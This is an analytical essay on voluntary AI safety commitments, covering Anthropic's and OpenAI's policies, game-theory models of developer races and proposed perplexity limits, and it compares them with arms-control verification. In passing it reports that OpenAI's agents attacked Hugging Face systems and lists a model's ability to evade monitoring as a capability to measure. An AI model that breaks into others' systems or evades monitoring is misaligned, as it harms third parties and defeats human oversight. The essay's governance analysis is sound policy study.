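
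Anthropic published this account while justifying a looser policy, so it had an interest in finding the old one unworkable. Still, the difficulty looks real, and better drafting alone would not remove it, because it is currently hard to write a threshold that is precise, quick to check and relevant to real attacks. A company could define its threshold as "doubles the share of novices who complete the main laboratory steps", but checking that would take a trial that might not finish before the model is replaced. It could instead use a score on a quick test, which it can check in an afternoon but which may be a poor measure of what real attackers could do.

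Anthropic's next step suggests a way around this. Because of its doubt, it switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies made similar choices that year. A developer can promise to apply such safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. That wording settles what happens in ambiguous cases, even though nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies.

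This default will sometimes impose safeguards on harmless models. That is tolerable for filters, which Anthropic says it could introduce at reasonable cost, but much harder to accept for a pause. If every model that *might* be dangerous had to wait for a year-long laboratory trial, the company would either stop releasing models or find reasons why the trial was unnecessary.

Scientific uncertainty also excuses only some of the vagueness, because a company can specify who may stop a release without a better science of model testing. In the SaferAI study, a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 39% on analysing and evaluating risk but 75% on governance, where the median score was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for measuring the risk may not exist yet, whereas risk officers, audits and board committees have long been used in other industries.

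### Vague goals with precise duties

This suggests a compromise in which a company keeps its goals loose but commits to specific actions and publications along the way. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is the most developed attempt. The company replaced some older commitments, including the one to pause, with public goals that it calls nonbinding and will grade itself on. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk.

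Anthropic's goals vary in how clearly they define success. One is to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security, which a company could do by assigning two people and announcing the work. Another is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) do. Anthropic could fail to meet the second goal, and outsiders would have a fair idea of what counted as failure.

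The duty to publish is much clearer. If seven months pass without a Risk Report, anyone can see the breach. The Seoul duty to publish a safety framework was just as clear, so Stelling and colleagues could list six signatories that had not published one.

But a vague term can keep a precise duty from applying. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable", which they describe as a very high bar, and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore judges whether its own redactions are extensive enough to require a reviewer. When it released the policy, it said that none of its current models required an external review, though it was already running pilots. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the goals and the Risk Reports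 and has separate sections on choosing reviewers and on their access. Requiring review of every report would be simpler.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to think that the reports and goals add significant value, partly because the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires outsiders to be able to observe the conduct and a competent body to be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Regular Risk Reports make conduct much easier to observe, and external review would provide some of the questioning, but neither gives anyone the power to impose consequences.

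The Risk Reports therefore leave the same gap as the White House commitments of 2023, because Anthropic could conclude in one that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. A procedural duty has to apply before release to affect catastrophic risk more directly. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level, which would add little burden. The directors would still have to decide for themselves what "acceptable" means, but they would have to do so before the release and under their own names.

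## Optional membership: what happens when rivals stay out

A board could keep a precise promise by holding back a dangerous model, only for a rival that never signed to release a similar one the next week. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and many of their colleagues signed a statement about this concern. According to The Decoder's summary of the statement, every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools to coordinate don't exist yet.

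The companies have an interest in saying that competition forces them to keep going, since it excuses them from slowing down. They can also resist that pressure. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to remarks by Sam Altman reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But that pause followed a frightening incident, and a promise has to work before one happens, while rivals are still developing their models.

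### A race between two developers

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model this worry as a game. Two developers race through about *W* steps of work towards a large prize *B*, such as control of a market. At every step they also share a small income *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost *c* per step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed *s* > 1, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses all its gains.

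The average payoff per step depends on what both of them do:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Work safely** | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Work unsafely** | (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p) × (sB/2W + b/2) |

The 2W appears because developers that finish together split the prize. An unsafe developer finishes in fewer steps, so its prize per step is *s* times as large.

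Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100 and *s* = 1.5. If the risk *p* is 60%, two safe developers earn 51 each per step and two unsafe ones earn 31 each, so both would prefer a safe race. But a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 61 and leaves the rival with 0.6, so cutting corners earns more whatever the rival does.

We can ignore *b* and *c* when finding the boundaries because the prize is so much larger. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if B/2W is larger than (1 − p) × sB/2W, that is, when *p* is above 1 − 1/s. The second boundary is 1 − 1/(3s). If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, working safely has the higher expected payoff only if *p* is above this value. The same condition determines which way of working spreads when developers copy whoever is doing well.

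With *s* = 1.5, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe work spreads and leaves the developers better off. Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to make developers work safely. In between, unsafe work spreads even though everyone would earn more if all worked safely.

The lower boundary implies that a one-in-three chance of disaster is worth accepting to get a product sooner, which looks absurd if the disaster means mass casualties. The figure is so high because a disaster in this game wipes out the unsafe developer's own gains and harms nobody else. If it also did outsiders damage worth ten times the prize, the lower boundary would fall to an eleventh of its value, about 3%. The upper boundary would stay at 78%, because the developers would still consider only their own payoffs. For catastrophic risks, the range in which competition leads to the wrong result is therefore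 much wider than the published one.

Whether a weak promise could help depends on the level of risk within that range. Up to a risk of about 67%, a developer gains by cutting corners even if it is certain that its rival will be safe. Between 67% and 78%, developers cut corners only because they expect their rivals to. At a risk of 70%, for example, cutting corners against a safe rival earns 46, less than the 51 from a safe race. A promise with no penalty behind it could help there by reassuring the rival. But a company planning to cut corners would make the same promise, because it also earns more against a safe rival (46) than against an unsafe one (23).

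### What optional pledges achieve in the model

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pledge to work safely before the race. It takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that refuses can work unsafely without any penalty, while one that accepts and then works unsafely may face a sanction. The developers can follow five strategies:

| Strategy | Accepts the pledge? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
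| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the rival also accepts, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it breaks the pledge |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe, and open about it |
| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but punishes a rival that breaks the pledge |

AU-out is the most common strategy when the risk is low, PS in the lower part of the range where competition leads to bad outcomes, and AS-out when the risk is high. In each case, the most common strategy is also the best one for the developers as a group.

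PS does well because it never stays safe against a developer that refused to sign. At a risk of 60%, two PS developers earn 51 each, minus a small cost for making the pledge. When PS meets AU-out, both work unsafely and earn 31. AU-out never gets the 61 it would earn by exploiting a safe rival, so staying out brings no advantage.

This is encouraging for optional membership, but "voluntary" in the paper's title applies only to joining. The other signatory or an outside institution punishes anyone who breaks the pledge. In the main example, the sanction cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher still overtakes the cheater, but if it stops the punisher completely, some cheaters survive. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing, although a sanction half as large works less well.

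Without the sanction, AU-in would earn 61 against every honest signatory, and honest signatories would earn almost nothing. The model therefore gives little support to the White House accord of 2026, which specifies no sanction.

It also effectively assumes that cheating is always detected, since it includes no detection probability. A signatory punishes a rival for unsafe behavior in an earlier round, and a race lasts about a hundred rounds, so a cheater has almost no time to benefit. The payoffs allow a rough correction. If a cheater lost everything when caught, cheating would still be worthwhile at a risk of 60% as long as the detection probability was below about 16%. At a risk of 40%, where cheating is more tempting, that threshold would rise to about 44%.

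The paper's case for optional over compulsory rules also needs some caution. It compares optional rules with sanctions on all unsafe work, which in the model suppress useful risk-taking when the danger is low. That is a real drawback for ordinary products, but a much smaller one if a disaster harms outsiders, because then little of this risk-taking is useful.

### When rivals can see who is ahead

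Real developers can also cut corners to varying degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models this by letting each team choose any level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A team's score is its capability minus its level of precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

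How hard the teams race depends on their enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how teams would behave if they knew nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
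|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity raise the risk. The effect of information is less obvious. Teams that know no one's capability all choose the same level of precautions, μ/(en), capped at 1 (full precautions). When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, because anything safer would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners and overtake. If the lead is small, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

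In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing, but knowing only about themselves can be more dangerous than knowing everything. For example, with two teams, if capability matters little and enmity is low (μ and *e* both 0.5), the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only about themselves and 67% when they know everything.

This is a reason not to publish how far along a company is, but not a reason to keep outsiders from inspecting its safeguards, since the information that raises the risk here is about capability. In practice it may be hard to inspect safeguards without revealing capability, because an inspector who tests a model for dangerous abilities also learns how good it is.

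### How much one outsider matters

Armstrong and colleagues did not study promises, but we can apply their rule to them. Suppose the leader's capability is 2.0 and the runner-up's is 1.9 (both figures are invented), *e* is 1, each team knows the other's position, and the teams keep any promises they make.

| Who promises full precautions | Winner's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
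| Nobody | 10% | 90% |
| The leader, whatever its rival does | Just under 90% | About 10% |
| The leader, unless its rival cuts corners | 10% | 90% |
| The runner-up only | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 0% |
| The leader, whatever others do, with a third team at 1.85 | 5% | 95% |

In the second row, a promise by the leader alone greatly reduces the risk of disaster. The runner-up needs to cut its precautions only slightly to win, so the winner is still fairly safe. But the leader then loses the race, which it considers as bad as a disaster, so it has no selfish reason to promise. A promise by the runner-up alone reduces the risk even more, because nobody is then chasing the leader.

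The last row shows how outsiders can more than undo the gain, so that the promise makes things slightly worse. With the leader out of contention, the two remaining teams race each other, and they are even closer together than the first two were.

All this assumes that outsiders fear a disaster as much as the signatories do and cut no more corners on safety than they have to. If an outsider were reckless, the result in the second row would not hold either.

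The effect of partial membership also depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the most helpful model available. If five companies filter such requests and a sixth offers an equally capable model without filters, the filters do little more than make the attacker switch. But a company can reduce accidents on its own. If it stops its agents from breaking into other people's systems, it prevents some break-ins whatever its rivals do. A company also loses little by adopting a safeguard alone if the safeguard barely slows it down, because outsiders can't get ahead by skipping it.

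The earlier rough estimate assumed that outsiders would not change their conduct. Signatories accounted for 80% of a 2% baseline risk, and the promise lowered the total by 0.12 percentage points. Outsiders accounted for the other 0.4 points, so their risk would have to rise by 30% to cancel the gain. If signatories accounted for only half of the baseline risk, the gain would be 0.075 points, and a 7.5% rise in outsiders' risk would cancel it. A promise that covers most of the danger can therefore still reduce total risk even if outsiders respond by becoming substantially more dangerous.

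### Promises that loosen when a rival does

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to lower its own safety requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote. The company dropped its pause commitment about sixteen months later.

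A decent argument for such a clause is that if attackers can already get what they want from a rival's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model annoy honest users and prevent few attacks. The clause might also attract members, since a company will sign more readily if it knows it won't be the only one held back. The PS strategy in Han and colleagues' model works on the same principle, because a developer using it doesn't stay safe when competing against one that hasn't signed.

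That argument works only if attackers can switch to another system. It fails for accidents and loss of control, because a second badly guarded system adds to the danger from the first. A clause limited to misuse would be much easier to defend.

The condition about staying "more protective" is also weaker than it seems. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI had promised 90 while a careless rival was at 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still satisfy that condition. Other companies with the same clause could do likewise, and the least careful developer would end up setting the level for everyone. The only barrier is the requirement about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

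In the table above, adding "unless its rival cuts corners" to the leader's promise raises the chance of disaster from about 10% to 90%. Real rivals won't follow the model exactly, but the direction seems right, because the clause removes the protection when competition is worst. The 2025 clause is also hard to reconcile with Altman and Pachocki's later statement that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, which Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

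### Limits that everyone would share

The other response is to get rivals to accept the same limit. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki still hoped for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had shared safety bars. On 22 November, he proposed what such a bar could look like in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and better models score lower. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 has a loss of roughly 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have got below 0.8.

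Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that kind of information makes racing worse. He judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

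Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns through rewards to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), reports Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an overall measure of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

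Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

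The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already raised the first problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). On OpenAI's graph, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, which makes them hard to compare across companies.

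These are good objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. Kaplan would add three measurements: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much a model speeds up AI research. If a company had to stop at whichever limit it reached first, moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would gain it much less. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure for many such schemes. Altman suggested discussing it as part of the standards that the White House signatories had agreed to develop.

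A better measure still wouldn't settle who has to join before the limit binds anyone. Kaplan describes labs adopting the common limits individually, which would put the first company to do so in the position of the leader that promises alone. Alternatively, a limit could take effect only when a named group of developers has accepted it, like the pledge in Han and colleagues' model. A company could then sign without risking its lead, though a single refusal might leave everyone unrestrained. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same idea to employees, who would agree to walk away from their work only if a minimum number at every frontier lab signed too.

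The group only has to include developers close enough to overtake the signatories while they wait, and it could let members withdraw if an outsider came that close. This exception would be narrower than OpenAI's 2025 clause, especially if someone other than the company wanting to withdraw decided when it applied.

Competition law may be a further obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can closely resemble a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Companies may therefore need a government's permission to slow down together, even though each can lawfully slow down alone, which is when it loses the most ground to rivals.

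## When a promise needs checking: theory and the record of arms control

Even if governments let AI companies slow down together, each company would want to know whether the others had slowed down. States have had the same problem with weapons for about a century. Some of their promises failed because nobody could check them, but in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union made sweeping promises without inspections and largely kept them.

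A promise needs checking if a signatory could gain by breaking it. A signatory that cares only about its own interests will cheat when

> gain from breaking the promise > detection probability × loss if caught

Suppose a company could gain 100 by secretly skipping a promised safeguard, but would forfeit 400 in fines and lost business if caught. The chance of detection would have to exceed 25% to deter the company. If the gain were 300, the chance would have to exceed 75%, and if the gain were above 400, even certain detection wouldn't be enough.

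Somebody also has to impose the loss. NIPP (2026), from a US think tank critical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If a detected breach has only an even chance of being punished, the detection probability in the example has to exceed 50%.

Late detection weakens deterrence further. Suppose outsiders eventually discover 40% of breaches. The expected loss is then 160, which is enough to deter the company. But if half of those discoveries come after the company has become too important for its customers to drop, it might lose only 50 from each late discovery. The expected loss falls to 0.2 × 400 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, which is too little to deter it. A large enough fine could deter the company even if it came late, but discovering a breach after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

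Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, include speed in a model of two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, the watching state can deter cheating when

> (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state notices a round that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the cheater would forfeit, *G* is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapon than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of a round. Success always becomes public in this model, which is why λ also appears on the left.

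A cheater who can finish quickly has to be watched much more closely. With invented values of *S* = 100, *G* = 400 and *k* = 10, τ has to be at least 22% if the chance of success per round is 10%, and at least 63% if it is 20%.

### What talk can secure

Some promises need no inspectors because each side wants to keep them as long as the other does. Suppose two states are deciding whether to build a weapon, and each gets these payoffs:

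| | Other state holds back | Other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Build** | 8 | 5 |

Each state prefers to hold back if it is more than about 71% sure that the other will. We call this the reassurance game. If the payoff for building while the other state holds back rises from 8 to 12, it becomes a temptation game, in which each state does better by building whatever the other does.

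Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making or breaking it carries no penalty. In the reassurance game, a phone call that raises each side's confidence in the other from 60% to 80% is enough for both to hold back. The call achieves nothing in the temptation game, because a state that fully believes the other's promise still does better by building.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in the reassurance game, a state that has already decided to build would make the same phone call. Similarly, a developer planning to cut corners would promise to work safely. Talk works best when a liar gains nothing, as when two ships agree on which side to pass. Otherwise the listener has reason to look for a costly signal, an action that an insincere state would be unwilling to take, such as destroying weapons it planned to use.

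### Two promises without inspectors

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. That August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, made any extension depend on a working inspection system and progress on other arms control measures.

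The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain rushed through some final tests before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union then kept testing for a few more days. In his November *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept the suspension anyway.

The inspection system was never set up. New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that in August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. The American pledge expired at the end of that year, and Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, promised only to announce any new tests in advance. The moratorium still held for another twenty months on little more than these two promises.

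The testing moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy (1962) said that the Soviet Union tested more than 40 weapons in two months, after preparing secretly for many months. The United States began testing underground within weeks, but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962. The three nuclear powers had taken six years, from 1953 to 1958, to conduct 231 tests in the atmosphere.

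The Soviet Union prepared its tests in secret, which gave it a head start. Better detection of explosions would not have saved the moratorium, since the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere and the White House could announce the tests as they happened. The side that keeps such a promise also finds it hard to stay equally ready. Kennedy made this point when he rejected another uninspected moratorium. The Harvard Crimson reported that he thought scientists could not be expected to keep preparing tests that might never take place.

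Underground tests were harder to detect because they resemble small earthquakes. American negotiators long wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union usually offered three. If inspectors had chosen tremors at random and always recognised a test, 20 inspections would have had a 20% chance of finding a single secret test, and three would have had a 3% chance. With ten secret tests in a year, the chance of finding at least one would have been 89% with 20 inspections and 26% with three. Modest inspection can therefore deter a cheater who has to cheat repeatedly, but not one who needs only a single breach.

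The 1963 treaty avoided the argument by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water while leaving underground tests legal. Burr and Montford consider it a significant success for public health because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but they note that it also made underground testing routine.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. States began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

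President Nixon had already renounced these weapons in November 1969, after officials judged their value for retaliation "not great" (Bidgood and Revill, 2026, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*). The United States had a large nuclear arsenal, so it had almost nothing to gain by cheating, and its compliance needed no inspection.

Soviet leaders evidently saw more value in the weapons. From about 1973 they expanded their programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

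Distrust, as well as temptation, may have led the Soviets to cheat. The United States destroyed its stocks publicly and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted plant, but Bidgood and Revill cite a senior Russian scholar's view that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did. An officer who was sure the Americans were cheating would have wanted to cheat even in the reassurance game. Regular inspections in both countries might have helped with both temptation and distrust, though it's hard to know how much evidence such an officer would have accepted.

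### What inspectors could and couldn't do in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. Members declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also inspects chemical plants. A member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, although none has. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes.

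Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed or destroyed. But government forces later attacked with chlorine several times, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. Members don't have to declare chlorine, because it has many civilian uses, but they may not use it as a weapon.

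Inspectors reported gaps in Syria's declaration, and international investigators attributed several attacks to the government, but the penalties for being caught were weaker than the detection. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN investigation in November 2017. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. The treaty's members didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, and a government fighting for its survival probably didn't care much about losing them.

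Syria still had far fewer chemical weapons than if it had kept the 1,300 tonnes. The treaty wasn't solely responsible, because the threat of air strikes brought Syria into it, but the inspectors made the demand behind that threat specific and could confirm that Syria had met most of it.

### Why the unverified cuts of 1991 worked

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union reciprocated. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were not legally binding and gave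 neither side a right to inspect the other.

According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, more than any arms control treaty had achieved. Estimates that Corin cites show the American tactical arsenal falling 77%, from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet arsenal fell 76–83%, from between 15,000 and 21,700 weapons to 3,590 Russian weapons. The high and low estimates of the Soviet arsenal differ by 6,700 weapons, almost as many as the whole American tactical arsenal held in 1991, which shows how little outsiders could check.

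The most likely explanation is that this was much closer to a reassurance game than a temptation game. A study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had found nuclear artillery expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete. The Russian politician Alexei Arbatov later said that Russia would have scrapped its weapons anyway. An official Soviet estimate put the savings from Gorbachev's measures at 11 billion roubles, and the Soviet economy was collapsing. After the failed coup of August 1991, Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, so he had a reason to want fewer weapons in circulation on both sides. Each country also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hundred hidden artillery shells would hardly have changed the balance of power.

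If both sides would have scrapped the weapons anyway, the promises had little effect. But some evidence suggests that they changed the timing and depth of the cuts. Bush's cuts went further than the Joint Chiefs had recommended, and the Pentagon's policy staff had opposed even the elimination of nuclear artillery. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev reported that many senior Soviet officials doubted the American offer and had to be persuaded to respond. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union broke up that December, though its army had already withdrawn tactical weapons from most of the republics.

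In July 1985, Gorbachev had announced a unilateral halt to nuclear tests and invited the United States to join, but Reagan refused. He said that the Soviet Union had "finished their tests" and that the United States would be unable to catch up. The Americans were then developing new nuclear weapons, whereas by 1991 both countries had largely completed their programmes. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral promises may work better when weapons development has levelled off. They also point out that Bush briefed Gorbachev privately before going on television and that the two leaders got on well, so we can't tell from three cases which factor mattered most.

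The informality later caused problems. The two countries never turned the cuts into a treaty, and the lack of reliable data led to recurring suspicions that the other side was not complying. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that the United States also implicitly kept the right to put the weapons back on ships in a crisis.

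### Inspection can reveal too much

Even if inspection can solve the temptation problem, states rarely agree to it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspections also reveal other secrets. A deal has to be transparent enough for the watching state to detect cheating, but secure enough that it can't use what it learns to attack or overtake the inspected state. States can't reach a deal if no level of inspection meets both requirements.

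In the model, states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed whether a state was arming and nothing else. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see any breach at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

The test-ban talks fit this account well. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that the Soviet Union feared exposing its vastly exaggerated claims about how many nuclear weapons it could deliver.

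Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons. That office was also responsible for his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so the access needed to verify disarmament could also put him in danger. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That seems too confident, because some American officials wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, but the trade-off does explain why a government with little to hide might still obstruct inspectors.

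Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow its construction, whereas a factory for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Downs and colleagues emphasised how much members of the naval treaties cheated, and espionage could not detect small excesses in tonnage. But governments considered those excesses tolerable because they expected to notice a large one in time to respond.

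Better inspection methods can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. A trusted third party can also limit what is revealed by reporting only whether a state has complied.

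The theory is persuasive, but hard to refute from the historical record. Coe and Vaynman rely partly on what officials said to judge how severe the trade-off was, and officials can use secrecy as an excuse. In their own account of the 1987 treaty, for example, Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

### When verification matters most

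The cases suggest that a promise needs verification most when several of these conditions hold:

- A signatory would gain by breaking the promise even if everyone else kept it.
- A single breach is enough. Ten secret tests are much easier to catch than one.
- The cheater can secure its advantage before others can respond, or the harm is irreversible.
- Rivals can't see the breach from outside, usually because the forbidden activity looks like ordinary business.
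- The limit is at or near zero. A few hidden warheads matter much more if everyone else has none than if everyone has a hundred.

Verification is worth much less if nobody will act on the findings, as in Syria. In that case, agreeing on a sanction before a breach occurs is more urgent than verification.

A promise to publish incident reports in a common format meets almost none of these conditions. A pause commitment may meet all of them, especially if one secret training run could give a company a permanent lead.

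### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

In one respect, AI companies should be easier to check than states. No higher authority can make the United States or Russia admit inspectors, but a government can order a company within its borders to admit them and fine it if it refuses. This advantage disappears for an agreement between American and Chinese developers, which would need the consent of both governments.

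Companies also have less to fear from inspection in some ways. A company could lose its lead over rivals if its training methods leaked, but its leaders, unlike those of a state, don't have to worry that inspectors will help someone overthrow them by force. Outside auditors already handle commercial secrets under contract, so it is easier for companies than for states to find a trusted third party. Model weights are a harder case, because a thief who copies them has the whole product.

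The physical comparison is less encouraging. AI development resembles the aircraft factories of the 1930s more than the battleships, because much of the same hardware and research serves both harmless and dangerous uses. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for similar reasons. An AI company also has no stockpile it could declare and destroy, since it wants to keep selling the model that worries people.

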